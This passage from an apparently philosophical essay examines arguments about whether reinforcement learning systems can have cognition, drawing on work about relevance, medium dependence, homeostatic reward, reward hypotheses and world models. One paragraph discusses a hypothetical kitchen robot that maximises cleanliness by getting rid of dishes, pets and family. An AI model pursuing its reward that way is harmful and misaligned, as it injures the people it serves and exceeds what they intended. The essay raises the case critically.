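He also gives the best reasons for doubt. Learning and liking appear to be different processes in the brain. Raising or lowering dopamine, which carries something like a reward prediction error, reliably changes how much an animal or a person wants a reward, but often not how much they enjoy it. Much learning is also unconscious, such as learning the sequence of movements for buttoning a shirt. If an animal can learn from a reward without enjoying it or being aware of learning, then finding the same learning rule in a program is weak evidence that anything feels good or bad to the program.

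The minus signs are even weaker evidence. Suppose every run of the pole-balancing program lasts the same number of steps, and a programmer adds 1,000 to every reward. The great punishment becomes 0 and every other reward becomes a large positive number, but the best policy stays the same because every policy's total rises by the same amount. If negative rewards were painful, this edit would remove the pain without changing the best behaviour.

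A program's training might matter morally even where its behaviour does not. An evolutionary algorithm can also produce a good pole-balancer. It tries many random controllers and discards the ones that do badly, so no individual controller has to go through the punishments used in reinforcement learning. Tomasik suggests that people who object to suffering may prefer this method, while people who object to death may find it worse.

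## Conceptual arguments: whether cognition needs a living body

Being alive is not a criterion in any of the tests of agency. Some biologists and philosophers think it should be, since every system that everyone agrees is cognitive is an organism. They may be making either of two claims. The constitutive claim is that being alive is part of what cognition is, so nothing non-living can have any. The practical claim is that a non-living system could have cognition, but engineers will not match what brains do unless they use living cells or something very like them.

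If the constitutive claim is true, the maze planner has no cognition, however well it plans, and a better learning rule would not give it any. If only the practical claim is true, the planner may already have some cognition, and engineers would still have to find out how far they can get before they run out of energy or suitable materials.

### The argument from relevance

Someone about to cross a road could attend to the speed of an approaching van, its colour, or the number of windows in the house opposite. She has to ignore nearly all of this before she can start working out whether to cross. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, base an argument for the constitutive claim on this ability. They distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, somebody has fixed the possible situations, moves and goals in advance.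 In a large world, such as a street, nobody could list everything that might turn out to matter. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Organisms live in a large world.
2. An algorithm works only in a small world, because it needs a defined set of possibilities and a goal before it can run.
3. So an organism must decide what is relevant, and thereby turn its situation into a defined problem, before any algorithm could solve that problem.
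4. No algorithm can make this decision. It would need a defined set of features to search, something would have to define that set, and so on without end.
5. Features are relevant only in relation to goals, so a system that decides relevance must have goals of its own.
6. A system has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself and could cease to exist.
7. Organisms meet this condition, and machines that run algorithms do not.
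8. Cognition is a more elaborate form of the ability to decide what is relevant.

It follows that no machine running an algorithm has cognition, and that includes every RL system.

Step 6 makes the connection with life. A living cell uses enzymes to drive the chemical reactions that produce its parts, including more enzymes, and maintains a membrane that holds those parts together. None of these components could last long without the others. Candle flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going for a while, but they don't make their own components. On this account, a cell's first goal is to keep producing itself. That goal makes sugar good for the cell and poison bad for it, without any designer. Jaeger and colleagues add that motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. They regard the "rewards" of RL as a metaphor, because somebody outside the algorithm sets its target and the algorithm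 has no drive to persist.

### Who decides what is relevant to an RL system

DQN, the Atari-playing system, is a useful test case because its designers did not specify which parts of the screen mattered. In a game with a ball and a paddle, the positions of those two objects affect the score and the colour of the border does not, so training should make the network respond to the objects and ignore the border. DQN therefore learns what is relevant on the screen, but its designers chose the pixel input, the fixed set of moves and the score as the goal.

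Jaeger and colleagues would not give DQN credit for its share, because they write that an algorithm that chooses among several frames supplied in advance is only working inside a larger frame. By that standard, it is hard to see how their own simplest example, a bacterium, qualifies. A bacterium finds food by adjusting how often it changes direction so that it swims up a gradient of nutrients. It inherited this response, which natural selection shaped by trial and error over many generations. Like DQN, the individual bacterium did not choose its frame, and humans did not choose to be unable to see ultraviolet light. In all these cases, the regress in step 4 stops at a set of sensors that the system did not select.

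The argument is supposed to apply to each organism, and a single bacterium has very few options, so it does not help to reply that evolution can produce new senses and actions that nobody could have listed beforehand. That is true of a lineage. A better reply is that the bacterium's frame serves the bacterium, whereas DQN's serves whoever wanted a high score. The argument would then depend entirely on the claims about goals in steps 5 and 6, and the objection to machines would be that they have no life to maintain, rather than that relevance is difficult to decide.

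Jaeger and colleagues also extend their claim about algorithms to the machines that run them without enough justification. An algorithm exists in a small world by definition, but a delivery robot has a camera that gets dirty and wheels that slip on wet leaves, even if its program doesn't mention leaves. If the slipping affects its rewards and is detectable in its camera images, the robot can learn to slow down. How well robots cope with such surprises is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the definition of an algorithm.

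Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They accept that an algorithm can imitate parts of the process and deny only that it can capture the whole. But they also say that an organism's choices are never optimal and only have to be good enough. Turing's plea for "fair play" applies here as well. If organisms can get by with a partial grasp of what matters, a machine's grasp does not have to be complete either.

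Jaeger and colleagues define a cognitive system as an agent that can take the world to be a certain way, whether or not it is, and can revise its model when its expectations fail. A bacterium realises relevance but has no cognition, because it is too simple to have a wrong model of the world. The maze planner meets every part of this definition except being an agent. If somebody blocks the exit overnight, the planner sets off the next morning with a false model and then corrects it. The only reason it doesn't count as cognitive is that Jaeger and colleagues reserve agency for living things, which is the point in dispute.

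### Lyon on biology and Searle on simulation

In 2006 the philosopher Pamela Lyon distinguished two ways to study cognition. In the anthropogenic approach, researchers start from the human mind and look for other systems that resemble it. In the biogenic approach, which Lyon prefers, they start from what organisms must do to survive and look for what cognition contributes. Jaeger and colleagues list her among those who treat cognition as a property of all living beings, including bacteria. People who tie cognition to life therefore disagree about what, if anything, it requires beyond life.

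A biogenic study of DQN would examine how its learned features benefit the system. They do not seem to, since DQN does not need points to keep existing. This gives followers of Lyon a reason to doubt that DQN has cognition, even if they accept that it sorts relevant pixels from irrelevant ones without help. But even if biology is a good place to start studying cognition, and every living thing has it, something non-living might have it too.

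Biology is also a narrow sample. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so researchers must separate what it needs from what it merely happens to have. Cognition in general raises the same problem, because all the undisputed examples of it descend from a common ancestor. They all have DNA and manufacture themselves, but sharing these features doesn't show whether cognition requires either one.

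In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding, and pointed out that a simulation is not the thing it simulates, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Jaeger and colleagues similarly accuse people who regard the brain as a computer of confusing a model with the thing it models. The biologist Robert Rosen had argued that no algorithm could fully capture the circular organisation of a living thing, but Matteo Mossio and others showed in 2009 that one can simulate Rosen's model in a standard mathematical formalism for computation. Jaeger and colleagues use the same distinction to reply that the components of a real cell physically build one another, while the symbols in a simulation do not.

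Searle's point holds for rain and for building cells, but not for everything. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and a driver can follow the route that a simulated navigator finds. Remembering, planning and deciding seem closer to adding than to raining, because they produce information that guides behaviour. DQN also actually plays Atari, rather than simulating somebody playing it. A follower of Searle could still object that DQN's learned features mean something only to the people who study them, so DQN has not decided that anything is relevant. One answer is Dretske's theory, on which learning can give a state its content.

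Searle allowed that a machine could think without being alive. He thought that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and that an artificial machine with the same powers could think too. So his argument supports only a limit on what programs can do by themselves.

### Chirimuuta on the cost of copying a brain

In Morse code, a dot and a dash can be short and long flashes, sounds or marks on paper, because only the difference in length matters. John Haugeland, a philosopher who wrote about computers, called this kind of property medium independence. If cognition is computation and computation is medium independent, cognition could in principle run on anything with enough working parts. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, considers this an empty victory if the alternative to a brain would be "a data centre the size of Asia". She proposes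 a practical version of the concept. What a system does is practically medium independent if and only if:

1. some formal description of the system can feasibly run on a fundamentally different material, such as silicon in place of living cells; and
2. that description accounts for every capacity that observers have found in the system.

"Feasibly" means with the resources that people can reasonably expect to have, leaving aside speculation about unrealistic technology.

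It is hard to build a model that both runs on silicon and reproduces everything a brain does. An artificial neural network runs on silicon, but it represents the electrical signals between nerve cells only roughly and leaves out the chemical ones. These chemical processes govern, for example, how the connections between nerve cells change, and Chirimuuta notes that models without them learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included all the relevant molecules might account for everything the brain does, but simulating these processes takes so much computing power that, in her view, nobody could scale the simulation up to a whole brain area.

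Chirimuuta thinks the chemistry matters because evolution had to save energy. Suppose you signal with your arm. If only up and down count, each position carries one bit. If the receiver can distinguish eight angles, each position carries three bits. The second code conveys more with the same arm, but the receiver will misread it more often, and you could not transfer it to a lamp that only switches on and off. Brains take a lot of energy to build and run, so natural selection favoured those that used little energy to signal, which meant exploiting whatever living cells could already do. Computers use extra energy to keep their signals separate from everything else in the machine. For instance, they need fans to stop heat from disturbing the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts,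 more than 100,000 times as much.

This is a good argument that an exact functional copy of a brain would take a great deal of energy to run in silicon, but it is less convincing about any particular ability. Evolution may have found a chemical way to remember a route that uses little energy, but that does not mean every other way would use too much. The wattages are also not directly comparable, because the cluster is not doing a brain's work. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists do not know how much detail a model can omit, and she cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex did surprisingly well against a more detailed one. She also leaves it to others to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate the chemistry, so nobody yet knows how impractical a digital copy would be.

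She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence, which she defines as the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness, will not be feasible on digital hardware. That definition covers far more than cognition, and she allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that people may wish to call cognition. One can therefore accept her argument and still hold that RL can produce some form of cognition.

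### The functionalist reply

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Functionalists therefore reject the constitutive claim. On their view, anything that stores what happened and makes it available for later decisions is a memory, whether it is in a brain or a machine.

Jaeger and colleagues are closer to this view than their conclusion suggests. They stress that self-manufacture is not tied to any specific arrangement of material parts, and that a cell's organisation persists while its components change. They therefore require a kind of organisation rather than a particular substance, so an artificial system that produced itself from unfamiliar chemicals ought to qualify, and they would call it alive. They disagree with functionalists about which organisation cognition needs. A functionalist can say that perceiving, remembering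 and choosing are enough, while Jaeger and colleagues insist that the system must also make itself. Whether the RL planner counts as cognitive depends on this extra requirement, and the argument from relevance gives no independent reason to impose it.

The functionalist reply is weaker against the practical claim. According to Chirimuuta, the philosopher Zoe Drayson argues that the physical properties of nerve cells obviously affect how the brain computes, but that this does not make the computation itself dependent on them. Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, points to the success of artificial networks as models of the visual system. Chirimuuta answers that a model can succeed by leaving things out, and that brains, unlike computers, were not designed to implement a formal system. Still, Drayson is defending a possibility in principle, and a functionalist can accept it while agreeing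 with Chirimuuta that achieving it would be impractical.

Recent engineering gives a more direct reason to doubt that machines must resemble brains. The Transmitter essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* uses the example of the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Ten years ago, researchers working on speech and language expected to rely on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves as circuits in the brain do. Transformers succeeded without such connections. They keep track of word order by tagging each word with its position, and they multiply one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to do with nerve cells. Their success shows that an ability can have more than one source, but not that transformers have every ability a brain has. The essay also mentions their "insatiable energy consumption", so their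 success does not refute Chirimuuta.

### Robots and lessons from living things

Even if machines do not need living cells, they might need to copy how bodies and brains are organised. In *Understanding Brain Functional Architecture Through Robotics*, Prescott and Wilson (2023) review robots whose controllers imitate parts of the brain. They describe the brain as layered, with fast but inflexible control at the bottom and slower, more flexible control at the top, so damage to the upper layers need not disable the lower ones. Kenji Doya proposed that the brain also combines different kinds of learning. In his account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn by reinforcement, while the cerebellum uses supervised learning and the cortex finds patterns without a teacher. If he is right, a system that learned only by reinforcement would lack two kinds of learning that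 the brain uses.

An experiment by Jun Tani and Stefano Nolfi shows what a system can learn without reward. They moved a virtual robot through two rooms with different obstacles. A lower set of networks learned to predict what the robot would sense next, and one network took over when it followed a wall and another when it turned a corner. A higher set learned to predict the output of the lower set, and it switched networks when the robot passed from one room to the other. Tani and Nolfi concluded that the system had formed concepts of the two rooms.

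The press release for the review, the University of Sheffield's *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition*, goes further. Its headline adds "unless connected to real world through robots", and Wilson predicts in the text that the next breakthroughs will come from copying more closely how brains develop and evolve. The experiments do not establish that much. Tani and Nolfi's robot was virtual, so its concepts of the rooms did not depend on a physical body, let alone a living one. Working brain-like robots also cannot show that other designs would fail. Robots are still a demanding test of theories about the brain, because a theory that omits something essential will not control a machine in real time. In *Brain-inspired Cognitive Architectures for Robotics*, Prescott (2025) still counts how the layers coordinate perception and action among the most challenging questions in science.

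Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, look for lessons in living things without brains as well. They define intelligence as flexible problem-solving, or reaching the same goal by different means. If experimenters give a tadpole eyes on its tail, the eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpole can still learn from what it sees. Flatworms exposed to barium lose their heads and then grow new ones that can function in barium. The paper derives five design principles from cases like these:

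- autonomy;
- growth through the self-assembly of active parts;
- continual rebuilding of abilities;
- use of the body's physical constraints;
- constant signalling that lets the goals of the whole guide the parts.

Pezzulo and Levin think this sort of flexibility is still largely unmatched in AI. They agree with Jaeger and colleagues that organisms produce themselves and set their own goals, but they do not rule out intelligent machines. They expect intelligence to be possible in many materials and suggest that even simple sorting algorithms may show some. The papers reach different conclusions from similar biology because Jaeger and colleagues require self-production for agency, whereas Pezzulo and Levin judge a system by the problems it can solve.

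The tadpole is good evidence that organisms cope with changes that no ancestor faced, but showing that a machine has to be built like a tadpole to do so would require comparing machines with and without the five principles. Another reason to want this comparison is that, according to the paper's disclosure, a company hoping to work on bio-inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

### An agent with a temperature to maintain

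An ordinary RL agent gets its rewards from a designer, and Jaeger and colleagues object that nothing is at stake for it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of a body instead. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Their model gives each of these conditions a set point, h\*, and measures how far the body's actual state, h, is from it. They call the total distance the drive, D:

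D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If temperature is the only condition, with a set point of 37 degrees, and n and m are both 1, the drive is 2 at 35 degrees and 1 at 36. Warming from 35 to 36 therefore brings a reward of 1, and warming from 37 to 38 brings a reward of −1, so the same heater is rewarding to a cold agent and punishing to a warm one. With larger exponents, need also affects the size of the reward. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance, and warming from 35 to 36 earns 4 − 1 = 3, but from 36 to 37 only 1. In the same way, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

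Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts future rewards. With separate time steps, the proof comes down to one rearrangement. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on without end. If you substitute the differences in drive for the rewards in the formula for the return, you get:

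return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so the only way to increase the return is to reduce the later deviations. With n and m again at 1, an agent that warms steadily from 35 degrees to 37 and stays there receives rewards of 1 and 1, then 0. An agent that first cools to 34 before warming to 37 receives −1, 1, 1 and 1. Without discounting, both routes total 2, so the agent has no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. With γ at 0.9, the direct route is worth 1.9 and the detour about 1.44.

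The model also explains how an agent can act before a disturbance occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent could either warm up or do nothing in response to the cue, and it learned to warm up. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) applies the theory to artificial agents and notes that it has also helped model more complex behaviour such as risk aversion.

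An agent of this kind has needs in the sense that its internal state determines what is good for it, and those needs make some features of its surroundings relevant. But homeostatic RL alone puts nothing at stake for the agent, because the programmer chose the target temperature of 37 arbitrarily. If the programmer had chosen 20, the agent would have learned to stay at 20, and nothing would have gone wrong. Searle's remark about the rainstorm applies here, because the temperature is a number in a simulation and nothing in the computer gets cold. The programmer could add a rule that ends the program whenever the number falls below 30, but that limit would be just as arbitrary.

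A 2019 proposal by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio comes closer. They suggested building robots from soft materials, with sensors throughout, that could be damaged and would have to keep their bodies in working order. They hoped that such machines might develop an equivalent of feeling. That hope concerns consciousness, but the proposal is also relevant to cognition, because a tear in a robot's skin really would make it work less well. If the robot learned by homeostatic RL, its designer could no longer choose the set points freely, because a set point could be wrong for the robot. For example, its battery would fail outside a certain range of temperatures, whatever temperature the designer chose.

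Jaeger and colleagues write that a system has no reason to act if it cannot perish "or at least suffer strain or damage". A vulnerable robot meets this condition, and unlike a smartphone, which can also break, it would learn to protect itself. It would still fail the requirement of self-manufacture, since a factory makes its parts and a technician replaces them. This is a real difference from an organism, but it is not obvious why it should affect whether the robot has something to lose. A person who relies on factory-made insulin has as much at stake as anyone else. If cognition requires only having something at stake, a non-living machine could probably qualify, but no RL system comes close to meeting the requirement of self-manufacture.

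### Why needing life is different from needing imperfection

The argument from self-manufacture gives no reason to add noise or forgetting to an RL system, because neither would make the program any more alive. Jaeger and colleagues say that natural agency does not rely primarily on randomness. An organism with a perfect memory would also still make its own enzymes.

Some machines already have imperfections without being alive. The Transmitter lists dropout among the methods AI took from neuroscience. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network during training, much as the connections between nerve cells sometimes fail to pass on a signal. Pezzulo and Levin argue that organisms have too little energy to track every detail of their surroundings, so they have to form simplified models, and that this helps them generalise. If they are right, the benefit comes from the limit, and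 an engineer can also impose a limit on an artificial network, for instance by penalising it for its connections.

Mortality is the imperfection most closely connected with life, and Jaeger and colleagues consider it the source of motivation. Yet the soft robot could be destroyed without ever having been alive. Even Chirimuuta's argument for living cells does not imply that their noise is useful. In her example of the arm, using more angles conveys more information but causes more misreadings, and a code with the same capacity and fewer misreadings would be better. One could agree with her that only living tissue will ever match the brain and still think the brain would be better without its noise.

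## Mathematical arguments about reward, thinking and limited resources

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that a single number, the reward, is a rich enough signal to produce cognition. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It must tell good nuts from bad ones, pick them up, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. All of these abilities help it avoid hunger, so none of them needs a separate goal to explain it.

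Silver and colleagues offer a hypothesis and a conjecture. Other researchers have proved theorems about idealised agents. These theorems are certain to hold for real agents only if those agents meet the theorems' assumptions.

### From reward to intelligence

The hypothesis is about what an agent needs in order to collect reward:

1. Environments like the natural world are so complex that an agent needs perception, memory, planning and other abilities to collect much reward in them.
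2. So any agent that does collect a lot of reward there must have those abilities.
3. This is true of many different rewards. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to find beaches, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

The conjecture is about learning:

4. The most general way to get more reward is to learn by trial and error.
5. So a powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence.

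Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent could learn all this in a reasonable time, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments.

They also concede several points to people who doubt RL. Their agent has limited memory and must act in real time, so if it spends too long deciding whether to run from a lion, the lion attacks. They count the agent's body as part of its environment, so they can agree that bodies matter a great deal. They accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee before it has had time to learn. They also accept that nobody may yet have discovered the algorithm a good agent would use. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can always blame a failure on the algorithms available so far.

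The agent's limited capacity is part of their case for learning. A human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, become a hunter or a farmer, and live through war or locusts. No brain could store the knowledge that every possible life requires, so each person has to learn what their own life requires. An agent with unlimited memory and an all-knowing designer could do without learning. Limited capacity, one of the brain's imperfections, therefore helps explain why brains learn. Engineers would not need to reproduce it deliberately, because every computer is also small compared with the world.

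### Circularity and hidden structure

Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that this makes it circular to explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares the explanation to a joke in Molière, where a character says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

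The second step of the argument is indeed close to trivial. If no agent can collect much reward in an environment without a memory, then an agent that collects a lot of reward there has a memory. But the first step could be false, because an environment can sometimes substitute for part of an ability, as the spatial traces did in Martin's memory experiments. Researchers can also check the hypothesis by testing for memory or perception without measuring reward.

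Roitblat also objects that designers supply much of the intelligence without noticing. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, apparently by a general learning method. Critics then showed that the way the network represented sounds already contained the information it needed. Roitblat makes a similar complaint about AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which started with the rules, a method for searching through moves, and only game moves to choose from. In his view, reward only selects among the options an agent already has, so a mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much it would gain.

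A reader commenting below the TechTalks essay replies that brains inherit their learning mechanisms from evolution, which selected them for survival and reproduction. On this view, reward shaped the inherited structure too, over a much longer period. A robot with four basic movements can also combine them into more than a trillion different sequences of 20 steps, and nobody has to program the useful ones in advance, so it is misleading to say that an agent already has all its options. Similarly, people learn to play the violin with a fixed set of muscles.

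Roitblat is still right that designers usually decide how to represent a problem, and that a general intelligence would have to do this for itself. Reward is not enough without a suitable learner and environment, and Silver and colleagues do not claim that it is. But these points do not support reproducing the brain's imperfections, because AlphaZero's designers supplied useful structure.

### The kitchen robot and the invention of codes

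Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot that earns reward for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect it to learn to recognise dirty dishes and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that it could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the family, unless a person specified in advance what it must not do. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants such a robot, but a robot capable of getting rid of a family would need perception, planning and an understanding of people. The example therefore shows that reward can produce the wrong behaviour, not that it fails to produce intelligence.

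Glukhov's argument about invention bears more directly on cognition. If some of the digits in a message are likely to arrive wrong, the sender can send each digit three times and let the receiver go by the majority. This reduces the errors but triples the number of digits sent. Trial and error could find the best number of repeats. A block code instead adds a short summary, such as a checksum, to each block of data, which the receiver can use to repair errors with far fewer extra digits. Glukhov considers the block code an invention, and he claims that an agent trained to maximise a single reward could never come up with it.

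The claim is true of an agent that can only adjust the number of repeats. If an agent can try any rule for turning data into signals, block codes are among its options, and a reward for accurate transmission that uses few resources would favour them. The agent might still never find one, since there are far more useless rules than good ones. Whether it finds one depends on how it searches, and Glukhov does not show that every search by trial and error must fail.

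He also regards the hypothesis as a revival of behaviourism, in which B. F. Skinner and others explained behaviour by an organism's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues reply that an RL agent can construct and use internal states. Glukhov answers that behaviourists never denied such states and only considered them secondary. But an RL theory makes specific claims about these states. A theory of the maze planner, for example, specifies what the planner's model contains and how the planner uses it, so researchers can inspect the system to check both.

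### One number for many needs

Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and reproduction. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that a single-number, or scalar, reward cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives. They recommend a vector reward, which keeps a separate score for each objective.

Their point is easiest to see with weighted sums. Suppose an animal can spend the day in a meadow with 10 units of food and no safety, in a burrow with 10 units of safety and no food, or under a hedge with 4 units of each. If food has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the meadow is worth 10w, the burrow 10(1 − w) and the hedge 4. Either the meadow or the burrow is always worth at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the hedge best, even though an animal that needs some of both should go there.

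A scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum, though. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model also produces a single number, but it penalises large shortages disproportionately. If the set points for food and safety are both 10 and the exponent n is 2, the hedge becomes the best choice, because its squared shortages add up to 36 + 36 = 72, while those of the meadow and the burrow each add up to 100.

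Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about changing priorities. A scalar reward fixes one trade-off between objectives. An agent that receives separate scores for food and safety can learn about both at once, and change its behaviour quickly when one becomes more important. They accept that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several objectives internally, but think building them in is more practical, so the disagreement is largely about engineering. They also warn that maximising a single reward is dangerous, which is a reason to be careful about building such agents whether or not they would be intelligent.

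### Which goals a reward can express

Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can take the form of maximising a sum of rewards. Michael Bowling, John D. Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out when this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles over them. They prove that a reward can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

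- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step.

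The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth excludes some simple goals. For example, a robot passes through two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and must press a different colour in each room. Every press earns a reward that depends only on the room and the colour. The two successful plans are red–green and green–red, and the two failures are red–red and green–green. Each pair of plans includes all four possible presses once, so both pairs have the same total reward. The successful plans therefore cannot both score higher than both failures.

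The goal breaks the fifth condition because the better colour in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first. If the robot's observation in the second room includes a record of its earlier press, a reward that depends on this record can express the goal. So the information a reward depends on limits what it can express, and a designer can often get round this limit by adding memory.

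Human preferences do not always meet the other conditions either. Since the 1950s, experiments have found that people violate independence when they choose between gambles, so a reward of this kind could not reproduce those choices exactly. That matters for modelling human decisions, but perceiving, remembering and planning do not require human preferences. The theorem also does not show that an agent could learn to achieve a goal once someone has expressed it as a reward.

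### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, even a model-free agent cannot become generally capable without knowing something about how its actions change the world. Their result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

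The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see its current state. It can get from any state to any other and always has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of their outcomes never change. The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal may be a series of sub-goals, such as reaching a machine, repairing it and then reporting to an engineer, and may also offer alternatives. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

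Richens and colleagues show that the policy of such an agent contains enough information to work out how the environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the estimate P̂ that someone can extract from the policy satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11, 0.11 when n is 51, and 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that can handle longer series of sub-goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

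The proof uses choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's attempts. With its first action, the robot must commit to one of two goals for the next 100 attempts, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. An observer can vary k, find where the robot's choice changes, and so estimate the 70 per cent without looking inside the robot.

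Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that pursues only immediate results can choose perfectly while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. To choose between the door and a window, a robot would need to know that the door opens more often, but not how often either opens.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the conditions of the theorem. The extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

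The theorem weakens Brooks's position, but it does not show that a general agent plans. An examiner could reconstruct a street map from a taxi driver's answers to thousands of questions about routes without proving that the driver consults a map in her head. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. Their result also does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, or agents like the maze Q-learner, which has values for a single goal and cannot accept another.

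Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might have to succeed at new tasks on the first attempt because failure could kill it, and that this would require a model of the world. A risk of death might therefore favour cognition. However, the proof depends only on success at a wide range of goals, so a machine that had to succeed first time for any other reason would also need a model.

### When thinking pays

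The intermediate steps of mental arithmetic bring no reward and change nothing outside the person's head, so it is not obvious why an algorithm that reinforces rewarding actions would reinforce them. Hanna and Corrado (2025) examine this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, where they define thinking as actions that neither bring reward nor change the world, but lead the agent to act in a way that brings more reward later.

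In their model, the agent's policy depends on a thought state τ as well as the usual situation s. At each step, the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which changes only τ. They assume that thought actions have predictable results, that no reward is negative, that the agent can always reach some positive reward, and that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks.

They first show that an optimal agent never thinks. Suppose an agent takes two thought actions and then an action worth 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the two-step delay reduces its value to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The agent could have taken the same action immediately and received the full 10, so a policy that thinks first is not optimal.

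An agent that is still learning can benefit from thinking. Suppose its policy in thought state τ₀ is worth 2, but it already has a policy worth 10 in τ₁. Switching from τ₀ to τ₁ takes one step, and this delay reduces the value from 10 to 9. The learning algorithm will reinforce the switch if no action on the world is worth as much. Hanna and Corrado prove that whenever their algorithm introduces a thought action, the new thought state has a higher value than the old one under the current policy. Another thought is worthwhile only if the improvement outweighs the delay.

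They illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions, where the agent starts with a bad policy in one thought state and a good policy in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent changes its thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly if it is close to the goal but thinks first if it is far away. After ten rounds, it has learned the right move in every position and no longer thinks.

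In a second test, the agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. It first learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner after the signal A and the upper left corner after B. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. An agent that could output A and B learned this much faster than one that could not, even though the signals had no effect on the grid. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B, and walk to the second. Agents without the earlier training did not learn the task. The trained agent that could not output signals eventually did, partly because moving down a few times in a row had a similar effect to outputting A.

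Their evidence from language models is weaker. They asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers, and none got more than about 7 per cent of the sums right. When they added a line of working to the question, accuracy rose to between 28 and 96 per cent. But the working contained the correct partial sums, so only one addition remained. The result shows that useful intermediate steps help these models, but it doesn't show that the models would produce such steps themselves.

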